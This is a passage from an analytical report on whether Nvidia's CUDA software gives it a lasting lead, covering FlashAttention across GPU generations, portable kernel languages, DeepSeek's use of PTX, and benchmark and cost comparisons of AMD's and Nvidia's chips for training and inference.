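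The time this saves depends on the chip. Nvidia's A100 can move up to about 2 terabytes a second to and from its main memory and do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At those speeds, moving 537 megabytes takes 0.27 milliseconds, while the two matrix multiplications take 0.11. After fusion, moving the remaining 8.4 megabytes takes 0.004 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed instead. Real kernels are slower than this, partly because they read the keys and values more than once, but the estimate fits the measured gain. Dao (2023) reports in *FlashAttention-2* that the first FlashAttention, from 2022, ran two to four times as fast as earlier optimised implementations.

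Fusing attention took some algebra, because softmax seems to need a whole row of scores before it can produce a single weight. FlashAttention goes through the keys in blocks and keeps three running values for each query: the largest score so far, *m*; the sum of the exponentials, *ℓ*; and an unfinished output, *o*. When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the kernel updates them:

m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

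ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) ℓ + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) o + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, o/ℓ equals the result of the unfused calculation, apart from rounding. The factor exp(m − m′) corrects the earlier totals whenever a larger score appears. A compiler that only merges neighbouring operations wouldn't produce this rearrangement.

Whether such work pays depends on how many chips will run the kernel. Suppose attention takes a fifth of the running time and a new kernel makes it 1.3 times as fast. The total time falls by about 4.6%. That saves about $46 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing, enough to pay a large team of experts, but only $46,000 for a company that spends $1 million. Because that is less than the cost of one engineer, the smaller company will sensibly wait for someone else to publish the kernel.

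### FlashAttention on three generations of chip

FlashAttention has needed repeated rewrites to keep up with Nvidia's hardware. The table gives the best result or range reported in each version's paper, as a share of each chip's peak arithmetic speed. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Kernel | A100 (Ampere) | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 25–40% | – | – |
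| FlashAttention-2, 2023 | 50–73% | 35% | – |
| FlashAttention-3, 2024 | – | 75%, later 85% | Does not run |
| FlashAttention-4, 2026 | – | – | 71% |

Dao roughly doubled the speed on the A100 without changing the hardware, mainly by dividing the work better among the chip's threads and cutting operations other than matrix multiplication. Each of those other operations takes about as long on the A100 as 16 operations inside a matrix multiplication.

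FlashAttention-2 ran on Hopper but left most of the chip's new capacity unused, because it did not use Hopper's ability to move data and multiply matrices at the same time. Bikshandi and Shah (2023), in *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion*, rewrote the kernel's forward pass, which computes the output, to use this ability and gained 20–50% in speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) went further by assigning some groups of threads only to load data and overlapping the softmax of one block with the matrix multiplication of another. This raised the share of peak speed from 35% to 75%, and the later published version reached 85% in a slightly different 16-bit format.

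FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Blackwell, because Nvidia replaced Hopper's matrix instructions with new ones that put their results in a new on-chip memory. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashAttention-4* that the best way to organise the calculation had changed too. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, each made up of 128 numbers, the two matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles on one of Hopper's processors and 1,024 on one of Blackwell's, whose matrix units are twice as fast per cycle. But processors on both chips compute only 16 exponentials per cycle, so the 16,384 that softmax needs for the block take 1,024 cycles on either. Softmax therefore takes half as long as the multiplications on Hopper, but just as long on Blackwell.

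Zadouri and colleagues responded by calculating 10–25% of the exponentials with a short polynomial, on arithmetic units that would otherwise have been used less. They also skip the correction by exp(m − m′) unless the maximum has grown a lot, and correct the result at the end. These choices suit the B200 in particular. The polynomial helps less on its successor, the B300, which computes exponentials twice as fast. Kernels may not carry over well even within one generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for Blackwell's consumer cards can't make full use of its data-centre chips.

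This history makes CUDA's compatibility across chip generations less useful to AI developers. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives the example of a program compiled for a Turing chip in 2018 that can still run on a Blackwell chip from 2025. But the fastest kernels use instructions that exist on only one generation, so on newer chips they either stop working or fall far behind kernels written for those chips. Nvidia and its users therefore have to rebuild a large part of Nvidia's lead in tuned software with each new generation.

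The FlashAttention paper for Hopper appeared 28 months after Nvidia announced the chip in March 2022. The paper for Blackwell appeared 24 months after that chip's announcement in March 2024, although the code came out before the paper. Nvidia's customers didn't have to wait for fast attention on Blackwell, because Nvidia's cuDNN library offered it early on, according to PyTorch. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but Nvidia's engineers then adopted many of its techniques, so newer versions of cuDNN perform about as well.

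### Have portable versions caught up?

For several years, Triton kernels fell further behind those written at CUDA's level. When PyTorch's developers introduced FlexAttention, its Triton kernels ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper. They have improved since then, but FlashAttention-3 has improved more, and they now run at about 60% of its speed. On Blackwell, Zadouri and colleagues measured their own forward pass at 2.1 to 2.7 times the speed of a Triton kernel that already used some instructions specific to the B200.

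FlexAttention, a portable tool, made experiments easy but left tuning to specialists. PyTorch's developers describe a common pattern in which a researcher tries an idea in FlexAttention, finds that it works, and then needs an expert to rewrite it in a lower-level language before it is fast enough to use.

In September 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah reported a kernel that ran 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 test cases on a B200 (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*). They wrote it in TLX, an extension of Triton that lets the programmer control threads, registers and on-chip memory directly. Its best result was 1,787 trillion operations a second, about 79% of the chip's peak.

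The gain is smaller for language models, which mostly use causal attention, where each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. In that setting, the speed advantage over FlashAttention-4 averaged 3.1%, and the forward pass was 1.5% slower. Some of the speed comes from approximations that take less computation. In the worst case, the error in one of the gradients was about six times that of FlashAttention-4, though both kernels passed the accuracy test.

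So programmers can use Triton's syntax and compiler to write a kernel as fast as any, but only by giving up the portability that was Triton's main attraction. The TLX kernel depends on memory and matrix instructions specific to Blackwell, so a team with an AMD chip would have to write another. PyTorch still keeps its plain Triton version of FlexAttention because that version runs on a much wider range of hardware.

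### Why DeepSeek used PTX

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 GPUs, a version of Hopper that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and send each token to only eight of them plus a shared one. The experts are spread across different machines, so the GPUs constantly send tokens to each other and collect the results.

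According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so the company's engineers ran both at once. They set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processors to handle the traffic. Data travels at 160 gigabytes a second within a machine, over Nvidia's NVLink, but at only 50 between machines. The kernels therefore send each token to at most four machines, then use NVLink to pass it to the right chip.

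The 20 processors that handle communication share a cache with the processors that compute, and can slow them down by filling the cache with data in transit. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this interference by using custom PTX instructions and tuning the size of each piece of data they sent. The technical report describes the reduction as significant but gives no figure for the training time saved by PTX alone.

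DeepSeek stayed within the CUDA platform when it used PTX instead of the CUDA language in a few places, though some commentators concluded that it had bypassed CUDA. PTX has been part of the platform from the beginning and runs only on Nvidia's chips. The kernels that use it are harder to move to another maker's hardware than ordinary CUDA code, which a translation tool can often handle. Writing PTX by hand is not unusual among experts. Nvidia says its CUTLASS library contains a good deal of hand-written PTX, and FlashAttention-4 uses some too. The company advises most developers against it, except in inner loops that run billions of times.

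Another part of V3's training better shows why a lab would want this level of control. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed over 16-bit ones. But its engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up the products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. They solved this by moving the partial sums to the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units after every 128 products. They also gave each small group of numbers its own scale, which the standard 8-bit routines didn't directly support. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

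DeepSeek's experience therefore supports both sides of the dispute over CUDA. Nvidia's libraries weren't good enough for an ambitious customer, and a capable outside team could replace parts of them. But the team could do this only because Nvidia documents its chips down to PTX and supplies tools for programming at that level, and the code it wrote tied DeepSeek more closely to Nvidia.

### Newer ways to write kernels

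Several newer languages are designed to give programmers most of the speed of low-level code with less effort. Each lets them describe work on blocks of numbers, offers Python-like syntax, or does both.

| Language | Who makes it | Chips it serves | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Tile | Nvidia | Nvidia's GPUs | The programmer works on blocks, and Nvidia's compiler assigns the threads and memory. cuTile is the Python version |
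| Mojo | Modular | Nvidia's, AMD's and Apple's GPUs, and CPUs | A complete language that resembles Python and also gives access to low-level details |
| Helion | The PyTorch team | GPUs that Triton supports, mainly Nvidia's and AMD's | Turns PyTorch-like code into Triton and tries many settings to find the fastest |
| Pallas | Google, as part of JAX | Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs | Lets JAX users write a kernel where XLA's own code is too slow |
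| TileLang | Researchers at Peking University, with DeepSeek among its users | Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and Huawei's Ascend through an adapted version | The programmer arranges the blocks and can control how data moves on the chip |

No common benchmark seems to cover all five. Their makers choose which kernels and chips to publish speeds for, so those figures can't be used to rank them. Some descriptions are also more of an aim than a result. For example, the PyTorch team calls Helion a language for "performant and portable ML kernels" in a title that *CAKE* (2026) cites. The attention results suggest that a language that hides the chip's details will fall behind whenever a new generation of chips changes how attention and matrix multiplication work, until its makers add controls for the new hardware.

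A Mojo program can use one set of source files for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so a team doesn't have to maintain two toolchains. But a programmer who wants top speed may still write and tune a separate version of the performance-critical code for each.

Chris Lattner, who created Mojo, thinks CUDA's age gives such newcomers an opening. He argues that Nvidia built CUDA for games, before the AI boom, and that it now contains layers of old technology. His history is slightly inaccurate, since Buck and Nickolls designed CUDA for calculations other than graphics. Lattner also has a commercial interest, especially since 凤凰网 describes Modular as a Qualcomm company, and Qualcomm also makes AI chips.

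FlashAttention-3, written in CUDA C++, took 55 seconds to compile a single forward kernel, and a release needed hundreds of kernels for different kinds of attention. FlashAttention-4, written entirely in Nvidia's Python tool CuteDSL, compiles a forward kernel in 2.5 seconds. Its developers think that people with a few months of GPU experience can now contribute to it.

Nvidia's general reply to its critics, that customers need hardware and software tuned together, doesn't address this complaint. The switch to CuteDSL is a better answer. The old C++ layer was a burden, but Nvidia fixed that by adding a new language on top of the same platform, and its users moved to that instead of to a rival's. Nvidia also dropped Hopper's matrix instructions after one generation, which suggests that compatibility holds back its chip designers less than Lattner's comparison with Windows implies.

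### Training without CUDA or ROCm

Code written in any of the languages above still passes through a chip maker's AI software at some point. Malyshau (2026), an independent researcher, tested how far a program could get without that software in *Meganeura*. The program, about 40,000 lines of code, trains and runs neural networks through Vulkan and Metal, the interfaces that games use to draw graphics. It doesn't need CUDA, ROCm (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) or Python, though on an Nvidia card it still uses Nvidia's graphics driver.

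He compared Meganeura with PyTorch on five small models and five devices, checking the outputs and gradients. The table gives Meganeura's time for one training step, excluding the final weight update, as a multiple of PyTorch's on the same device. Both programs used 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

| Model | Nvidia RTX 5070, against PyTorch with CUDA | AMD RX 7900 XT, against PyTorch with ROCm |
|---|---|---|
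| SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| SmolVLA, part of a robot-control model | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| A reduced image generator | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| The encoder of Whisper-tiny, a speech model | 2.78 | 0.90 |

On AMD's card, Meganeura, a portable program written by one person, trained three of the five models faster than PyTorch with ROCm. On Nvidia's card, it took about two to three times as long as PyTorch with CUDA, and up to 4.6 times as long when both programs could use their faster, less precise arithmetic. The most likely reason is that PyTorch with CUDA uses Nvidia's card more efficiently than PyTorch with ROCm uses AMD's. Meganeura's kernels could also happen to suit AMD's design better.

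Malyshau traced the largest gaps to particular kernels, especially the backward passes of convolution and attention, and found no sign that the graphics interfaces caused them. So CUDA's advantage in this test came from tuning, which others can in principle reproduce. But the test differs greatly from the work that drives Nvidia's sales. The models are tiny, each runs on a single consumer card, and Meganeura doesn't support training across many chips.

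### Do a few writers make everyone dependent?

CUDA's defenders often argue that few people write kernels but everyone depends on them, and the evidence supports that description. More than a thousand code repositories have adopted FlexAttention, and vLLM ships FlashAttention-3 to its users. The group behind these kernels is small. Tri Dao helped write all four versions of FlashAttention. Jay Shah of Colfax Research worked on the early Hopper rewrite, on versions 3 and 4, and on the TLX kernel that overtook version 4.

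The dependence doesn't necessarily protect Nvidia. If a few hundred people write the kernels that matter, a rival needs to hire or win over only a few hundred people, and can ignore the other 11 million developers. Buck's 130 person-years on DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $65 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year, or the price of fewer than 2,200 accelerators at $30,000 each. The rival pays this once for all its customers, so each customer's switching cost *S* in the earlier sum no longer includes rewriting the standard kernels.

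Money may be less of an obstacle than the experts' own preferences. Only one of FlashAttention-4's six authors worked for Nvidia. The others were at Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Together AI and Georgia Tech, and they wrote for Blackwell because most large users of AI were buying it. Nvidia then used their ideas in cuDNN. The best outside engineers improve Nvidia's products for their own reasons, while a smaller rival usually has to pay for similar work. Counting CUDA developers doesn't capture this network effect. It would weaken if big buyers moved to other chips, since the experts would probably follow them. AI could also weaken it by making expertise less scarce. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote FlashAttention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell without Nvidia's libraries, although it wrote them in CUDA.

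People who need unusual operations are in a weaker position, because no rival will spend millions on a kernel that a few hundred scientists use. Behler and colleagues say their field does most of its work on Nvidia's GPUs because CUDA and the open-source software around it are mature, and that the field has little power to get large vendors to support its operations. They consider lock-in a real risk, and propose that the field agree on a short list of shared operations, define a common interface for each, and accept Nvidia's fast versions only behind interfaces that other implementations can also use.

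## Do the same models run as well on AMD's chips?

AMD's GPUs are the closest substitute for Nvidia's, and its engineers have made programming them as similar to CUDA as they can. Most PyTorch models now run on AMD's GPUs with little or no change. Whether they run as fast as on Nvidia's depends on the model, the serving software and how many chips work together.

### How AMD made its chips look familiar

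ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is a mostly open-source collection of compilers, drivers, libraries and tools. It includes HIP, a C++ programming interface whose function names closely match CUDA's. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes `hipMalloc`, and `cudaMemcpy`, which copies data, becomes `hipMemcpy`. A tool called HIPIFY makes most of these replacements automatically. PyTorch's developers use a similar tool to convert PyTorch's CUDA kernels to HIP.

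PyTorch keeps the name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs, so the line `model.to("cuda")` works on either company's chips. AMD supplies its functions under CUDA's entries in PyTorch's dispatcher, rather than in the slot PyTorch reserves for new kinds of chip. These functions call AMD's libraries instead of Nvidia's.

| Job | Nvidia's software | AMD's software |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt, rocBLAS |
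| Neural network routines | cuDNN | MIOpen, and AITER for language models |
| Building blocks for matrix kernels | CUTLASS | Composable Kernel |
| Exchange between chips | NCCL | RCCL |
| Serving language models | TensorRT-LLM | ATOM |

Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips up to the MI355X, its main AI chip of 2025 and 2026, use groups of 64. Moving a kernel that relies on the group size from Nvidia's chips to AMD's therefore takes more than changing function names.

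HIP can also lag behind CUDA. When a GPU runs short of memory, a serving engine can move the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to the CPU's memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that vLLM did this inefficiently on AMD's chips. It had to copy pieces of data one after another because HIP had no function for copying many in one batch until ROCm 7.14.

### The 2024 training comparison

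*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, December 2024) reported on five months of training tests and concluded that CUDA still protected Nvidia's lead. Based on its specifications, AMD's MI300X should have been faster than Nvidia's H100, but it was slower in matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta used to train a Llama model. The conclusion was a change for Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who had predicted in January 2023 that PyTorch 2.0 and Triton would break CUDA's hold.

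| | H100 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| Rated 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989 | 1,307 |
| Measured 16-bit speed | about 720 | about 620 |
| Share of rated speed | 73% | 47% |
| Measured 8-bit speed | about 1,280 | about 990 |

The MI300X's figures came from a software build that one of AMD's principal engineers had made by hand, and which took about five hours to compile. Nvidia's figures came from software that anyone could download.

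The team then trained four models on single servers: a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT, Llama 3 8B, a four-layer stand-in for Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 and H200 beat the MI300X on all four, whether the MI300X ran AMD's public software or the special build. The gap was more than 2.5-fold on Mistral. That model uses a variant of attention that relied on FlexAttention, which had worked on Nvidia's chips since August but didn't yet work properly on AMD's.

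With an experimental software build that AMD sent just before publication, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on the two Llama models and came close to the H100 on Mistral, though it still lost on the small GPT. The hardware was the same, so software must have caused much of the earlier gap. But hardly any customers would have been running that build.

Many of the faults had little to do with writing advanced kernels. PyTorch has two common ways to request a matrix multiplication, and for months one of them used AMD's older, slower library. For a couple of months, PyTorch's built-in attention ran at under 20 trillion operations per second on the MI300X, and AMD noticed only after a user filed a bug report. AMD fixed another attention error internally in May 2024, but the fix didn't reach a public version of PyTorch until October. Users also had to spend an hour or two tuning the matrix library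 for each model, and had to retune it after any small change to their code. Nvidia's library usually selected a good kernel automatically.

With two servers, the H100's lead was 10–25%. In a test of 32 GPUs adding up their results, the MI300X ran at half the H100's speed for typical message sizes. This was partly because two MI300Xs in a server could exchange data at only 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 450 for any two H100s. Software widened the gap, since the team behind RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, had steady access to fewer than 32 GPUs for development, while Nvidia's equivalent team could use a cluster of 11,000.

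Patel and colleagues also noted that AMD had never submitted results to MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Nvidia had entered a run on more than 11,000 H100s. AMD made its first submission in June 2025, for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a far smaller job than training one from scratch. MLPerf results are a poor guide to everyday software performance, because companies tune their entries in ways that ordinary customers wouldn't. There is still much less public evidence about large training runs on AMD's chips than about inference.

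### What AMD fixed

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted SemiAnalysis soon after the article appeared. In April 2025, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described a company with a new sense of urgency. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis first gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. They now give it a great chance, if it can solve its production problems and give its own programmers enough GPUs.

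The most useful change for customers came in January 2026, when official vLLM releases gained stable ROCm support. AMD's programmers also became much faster at fixing problems with new models. On 1 March 2026, the MI355X was about ten times slower than Nvidia's B200 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Twenty-five days later, it was close to the B200 on a single server, mostly because of a fix to how vLLM chose AMD's attention kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. The 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro first ran on the MI355X at 20 tokens a second per GPU, and SemiAnalysis measured 2,256 after 26 days.

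These impressive recoveries also show how badly a new model can run on AMD's chips at first. A company that sells access to each new open-weight model as it appears may lose customers during a month's delay, but the delay matters little to a company that will use one model for a year.

Testing is still a weakness. AMD wanted its chips to be covered at least 90% as well as Nvidia's by July 2026 in the tests that can block a faulty change to vLLM, but it missed the target after its managers moved machines away from the team. Some faults have produced wrong answers rather than slow ones. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost zero on a set of school maths problems when it was spread over several AMD servers in one particular way, while a simpler set-up got over 95% of them right. AMD fixed that fault, but in July Shan and colleagues reported another, which AMD had declined to prioritise.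 It cut the score from about 94% to 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once.

### How InferenceX compares chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark it launched in 2025 as InferenceMAX. It continually reruns the tests on more than 1,000 chips, so the results change as the software improves.

A chip's speed at serving a language model depends on how many users it handles at once. Serving more users together raises its total output, because it can read the model's weights from memory once and use them for everyone, but it slows each person's answer. InferenceX therefore compares chips at the same number of tokens per second per user.

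Its older tests use prompts of fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out. In 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the typical request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the server has to store the KV cache, find it again and move it efficiently. Fixed prompts mainly test the chip and its kernels, while AgentX also tests the software around them.

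### Results on one server

AMD does well with fixed prompts on a single eight-GPU server. SemiAnalysis found the MI355X up to 40% cheaper per token than the B200 on GLM-5, another Chinese model, when both used 8-bit numbers and the SGLang engine. AMD reached that result 14 weeks after the model's release. *Architecture-Aware LLM Inference Optimization on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Georgiou, 2026) tested four models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters on eight older MI325X chips, using vLLM.

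*AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, July 2026), a study made in partnership with AMD, compared the two chips on three models. The MI355X typically processed 1.30 times as many tokens as the B200 on GPT-OSS-120B, 1.27 times as many on Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.86 times as many on Kimi-K2.6. With long texts and many users, its larger memory helped it outperform the B200 on Kimi-K2.6 as well.

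AMD does less well in AgentX. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026. Nvidia and Inferact, a company behind vLLM, then improved the engine enough to put the B200 ahead, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the MI355X's cost per token at about 2.4 times the B200's with 4-bit numbers and 50 tokens a second per user. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times as well as AMD's at 90 tokens a second per user, with both running SGLang.

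Quilici and colleagues attribute AMD's weaker results on longer prompts to its managers, who rewarded work on short, single requests, rather than to the chips. The results for MiniMax M3 fit this explanation, since AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on that model in July but was far behind in the agent test in August.

Nvidia's software can fail too, as it did with Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on one B200 server, so vLLM had to split its layers across servers. Until recently, vLLM couldn't combine this split with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. As a result, the MI355X performed much better than the B200, although the MI355X's own kernels had been unusable for long sessions during the model's first week.

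### Results on many servers

Large services often use separate chips for reading the prompt and writing the answer, because reading needs mostly arithmetic and writing needs mostly fast memory. They also spread a mixture-of-experts model's small networks over dozens of chips, which leaves each chip more memory for users' KV caches. Both methods move a lot of data between chips.

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack through NVLink. As *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, while ordinary eight-GPU servers communicate with each other over a slower network. AMD had no equivalent rack in the MI355X's generation.

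AMD's software made this disadvantage worse. AMD had working versions of the main techniques for running a model across many servers, but they often broke when combined. By July 2026, several combinations worked for particular models. In August, splitting DeepSeek V4 Pro across two MI355X servers still gave only slight gains at high throughput, and it slowed answers when few people were using the system. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows the MI355X costing roughly eight to nine times as much per token as the GB300 rack at three different speeds per user.

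AMD objected in March that Nvidia was comparing chips running in different modes. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argues that the MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same mode. That comparison is useful for judging the chips, but it leaves out the mode in which customers get the most from their racks.

AMD's answer is Helios, a rack of 72 new MI455X chips. According to ITPro's *AMD hops on the agentic bandwagon at Advancing AI 2026*, the company promises token costs up to 18 times lower than the MI355X's. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, but its instruction set is new, so AMD's engineers have to rewrite and retest many kernels. In July, Shan and colleagues found no working software for spreading a model's experts across a Helios rack. Nvidia reports that its own next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 30 times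 the GB300's agent throughput per megawatt in preview tests.

### When is a slower chip the better buy?

A chip's cost per token is its hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If AMD's chip costs *p*ₐ an hour and produces *r*ₐ tokens, and Nvidia's costs *p*ₙ and produces *r*ₙ, AMD's is cheaper per token when

*r*ₐ / *r*ₙ > *p*ₐ / *p*ₙ

A chip at $2 an hour therefore beats one at $3 if it delivers more than two thirds of the throughput.

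SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3*, with data up to 4 December 2026, compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's chips on AgentX, using 4-bit numbers at 125 tokens a second per user. The MI355X ran SGLang and produced 11,648 tokens a second, counting input and output. Nvidia's chips ran SGLang under Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for coordinating many servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) pays $1.48 an hour to own and run an MI355X, compared with $1.73 for a B200, $1.86 for a GB200, $2.26 for a B300 and $2.31 for a GB300.

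| Nvidia system | Tokens per second per GPU | MI355X's throughput, as a share of Nvidia's | Share it needs to break even | Cheaper per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 14,724 | 79% | 86% | B200 |
| B300 | 17,282 | 67% | 65% | MI355X, by a little |
| GB200 NVL72 | 24,804 | 47% | 80% | GB200 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 52,305 | 22% | 64% | GB300 |

Each GPU in the GB200 rack produced 1.7 times as much as a B200, although both are Blackwell chips. The B200 produced only 1.3 times as much as the MI355X. So most of the GB200's lead over AMD probably comes from the rack and how the software uses it.

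The result depends on the speed users want. In a separate comparison of Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X on the same model, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chip had 95% of Nvidia's throughput at 82 tokens a second per user, 79% at 145 and 62% at 208. The MI355X breaks even at 65% of the B300's throughput, so it was cheaper at the two lower speeds and more expensive at the highest.

Figures for the same system can also vary a lot. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, the GB300 produces only 17,187 tokens a second at 130 per user, a third of the December figure at nearly the same speed per user, and the MI355X is just 16% more expensive. Newer software or a different set-up probably explains most of the difference. A buyer would be unwise to choose hardware based on one ranking.

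Most companies rent their chips, and rental prices favour AMD more than ownership costs do. In July 2026, Lewis and colleagues found that the cloud company Vultr charged $2.59 an hour for an MI355X and $3.50 for a B200, so the MI355X breaks even there at 74% of the B200's throughput. Oracle charged $8.60 and $14.00, which lowers the break-even point to 61%. On GLM-5.3, the MI355X reaches 79% of the B200's throughput. For the same output, it is therefore more expensive for a hyperscaler that owns its chips, but about 6% cheaper for a Vultr customer and 22% cheaper for an Oracle customer.

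These prices also give a rough idea of the premium renters pay for Nvidia. At Vultr, a B200 costs 35% more than an MI355X but does only 26% more work on this model. The difference could reflect Nvidia's easier software, its more reliable performance on other models, or the smaller number of clouds that offer the MI355X. Cheap AMD rentals are fairly new. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, May 2025) described AMD rental prices as inflated.

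Lewis and colleagues used average prices of $4.71 for AMD's MI355X and $7.80 for Nvidia's chip. At those prices, the MI355X breaks even if it runs at 60% of the Nvidia chip's speed. It was slower on Kimi-K2.6 but produced 42% more tokens per dollar. However, the averages include one cloud that offered only AMD's chip and another, twice as expensive, that offered only Nvidia's. At Vultr's prices, the MI355X's advantage falls to 16%.

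Any saving from using AMD's chips has to cover the cost of switching. On Kimi-K2.6, an MI355X does as much work in an hour as a B200 does in 0.86 hours. At Vultr's prices, that work costs $2.59 on the MI355X and $3.01 on the B200, a saving of 42 cents per MI355X-hour. A company with the $5 million switching cost assumed earlier would need about 12 million chip-hours to recover it, or 16 months with 1,000 chips. If the company serves a standard model through vLLM and needs only $50,000 of engineering work, it would recover that in seven weeks with 100 chips.

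### Does inference make CUDA irrelevant?

Marshall Choy of Rebellions said in August 2026 that CUDA no longer matters for inference. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, had made a similar point in July, saying that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). Dieckman argued that AI companies work with serving engines, and that the tools beneath those engines translate their requests for whichever chip the companies use. He added that AI agents had begun to help customers tune their software for AMD. Both men sell chips that compete with Nvidia's, and the customers Dieckman meets are probably the ones least tied to CUDA.

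An application can send the same request to vLLM and get the same kind of answer whether vLLM is running on an Nvidia or an AMD chip. AI agents seem to help with moving software to AMD's chips. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD's hardware.

But the 20-fold gap on Qwen3.5, with the same engine on both chips, shows how much can depend on layers that users don't see. An engine may also lack a feature on one kind of chip. For long texts, vLLM can split the KV cache among several GPUs to read it in parallel, but in August 2026 none of its attention backends for AMD supported this.

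Nvidia also competes strongly in the open-source contest that Choy described, as its work on vLLM for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. AMD's fastest results often come from ATOM, its own engine. On Kimi K3, the MI355X with ATOM beat the GB300 rack with vLLM on performance per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds. Yet Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs don't want to run ATOM in production because it lacks too many features. They urge AMD to move ATOM's improvements into vLLM.

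Nvidia's reply, that inference needs more tuning of the whole system, fits the results for racks and long agent sessions. In an extreme case in August, running GLM-5.3 with SGLang at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's cost per token was as little as a fifth of AMD's. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calculated that Nvidia's would have stayed lower even if AMD had given its chips away, because of AMD's power and hosting costs. In the December ranking, at 125 tokens a second, the MI355X's cost per token was only 9% higher than the B200's. The speeds differ, so the two figures don't measure AMD's progress exactly, but a gap that looked too large for any discount to close may have lasted only a few months.

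Some of the system that Nvidia tunes isn't part of CUDA, such as NVLink, which is hardware. Some of it is open to rivals. NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving KV caches between servers, is open source, and in June 2026 its maintainers accepted code from AMD that makes it work on AMD's chips.

Dieckman's argument is strongest for a company that runs an established model on single servers, with short prompts and no need for very fast answers. That kind of work is a shrinking share of the total. Quilici and colleagues say long sessions with AI agents now dominate the traffic of production inference services, and AMD's open-source software has been weakest in those sessions.

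## What does it take to run PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips?

AMD could imitate CUDA closely because its GPUs work much like Nvidia's. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are different kinds of chip, and neither company offers a near-copy of CUDA for them. In October 2026, both released software that lets developers run ordinary PyTorch programs on these chips by changing little more than the name of the device.

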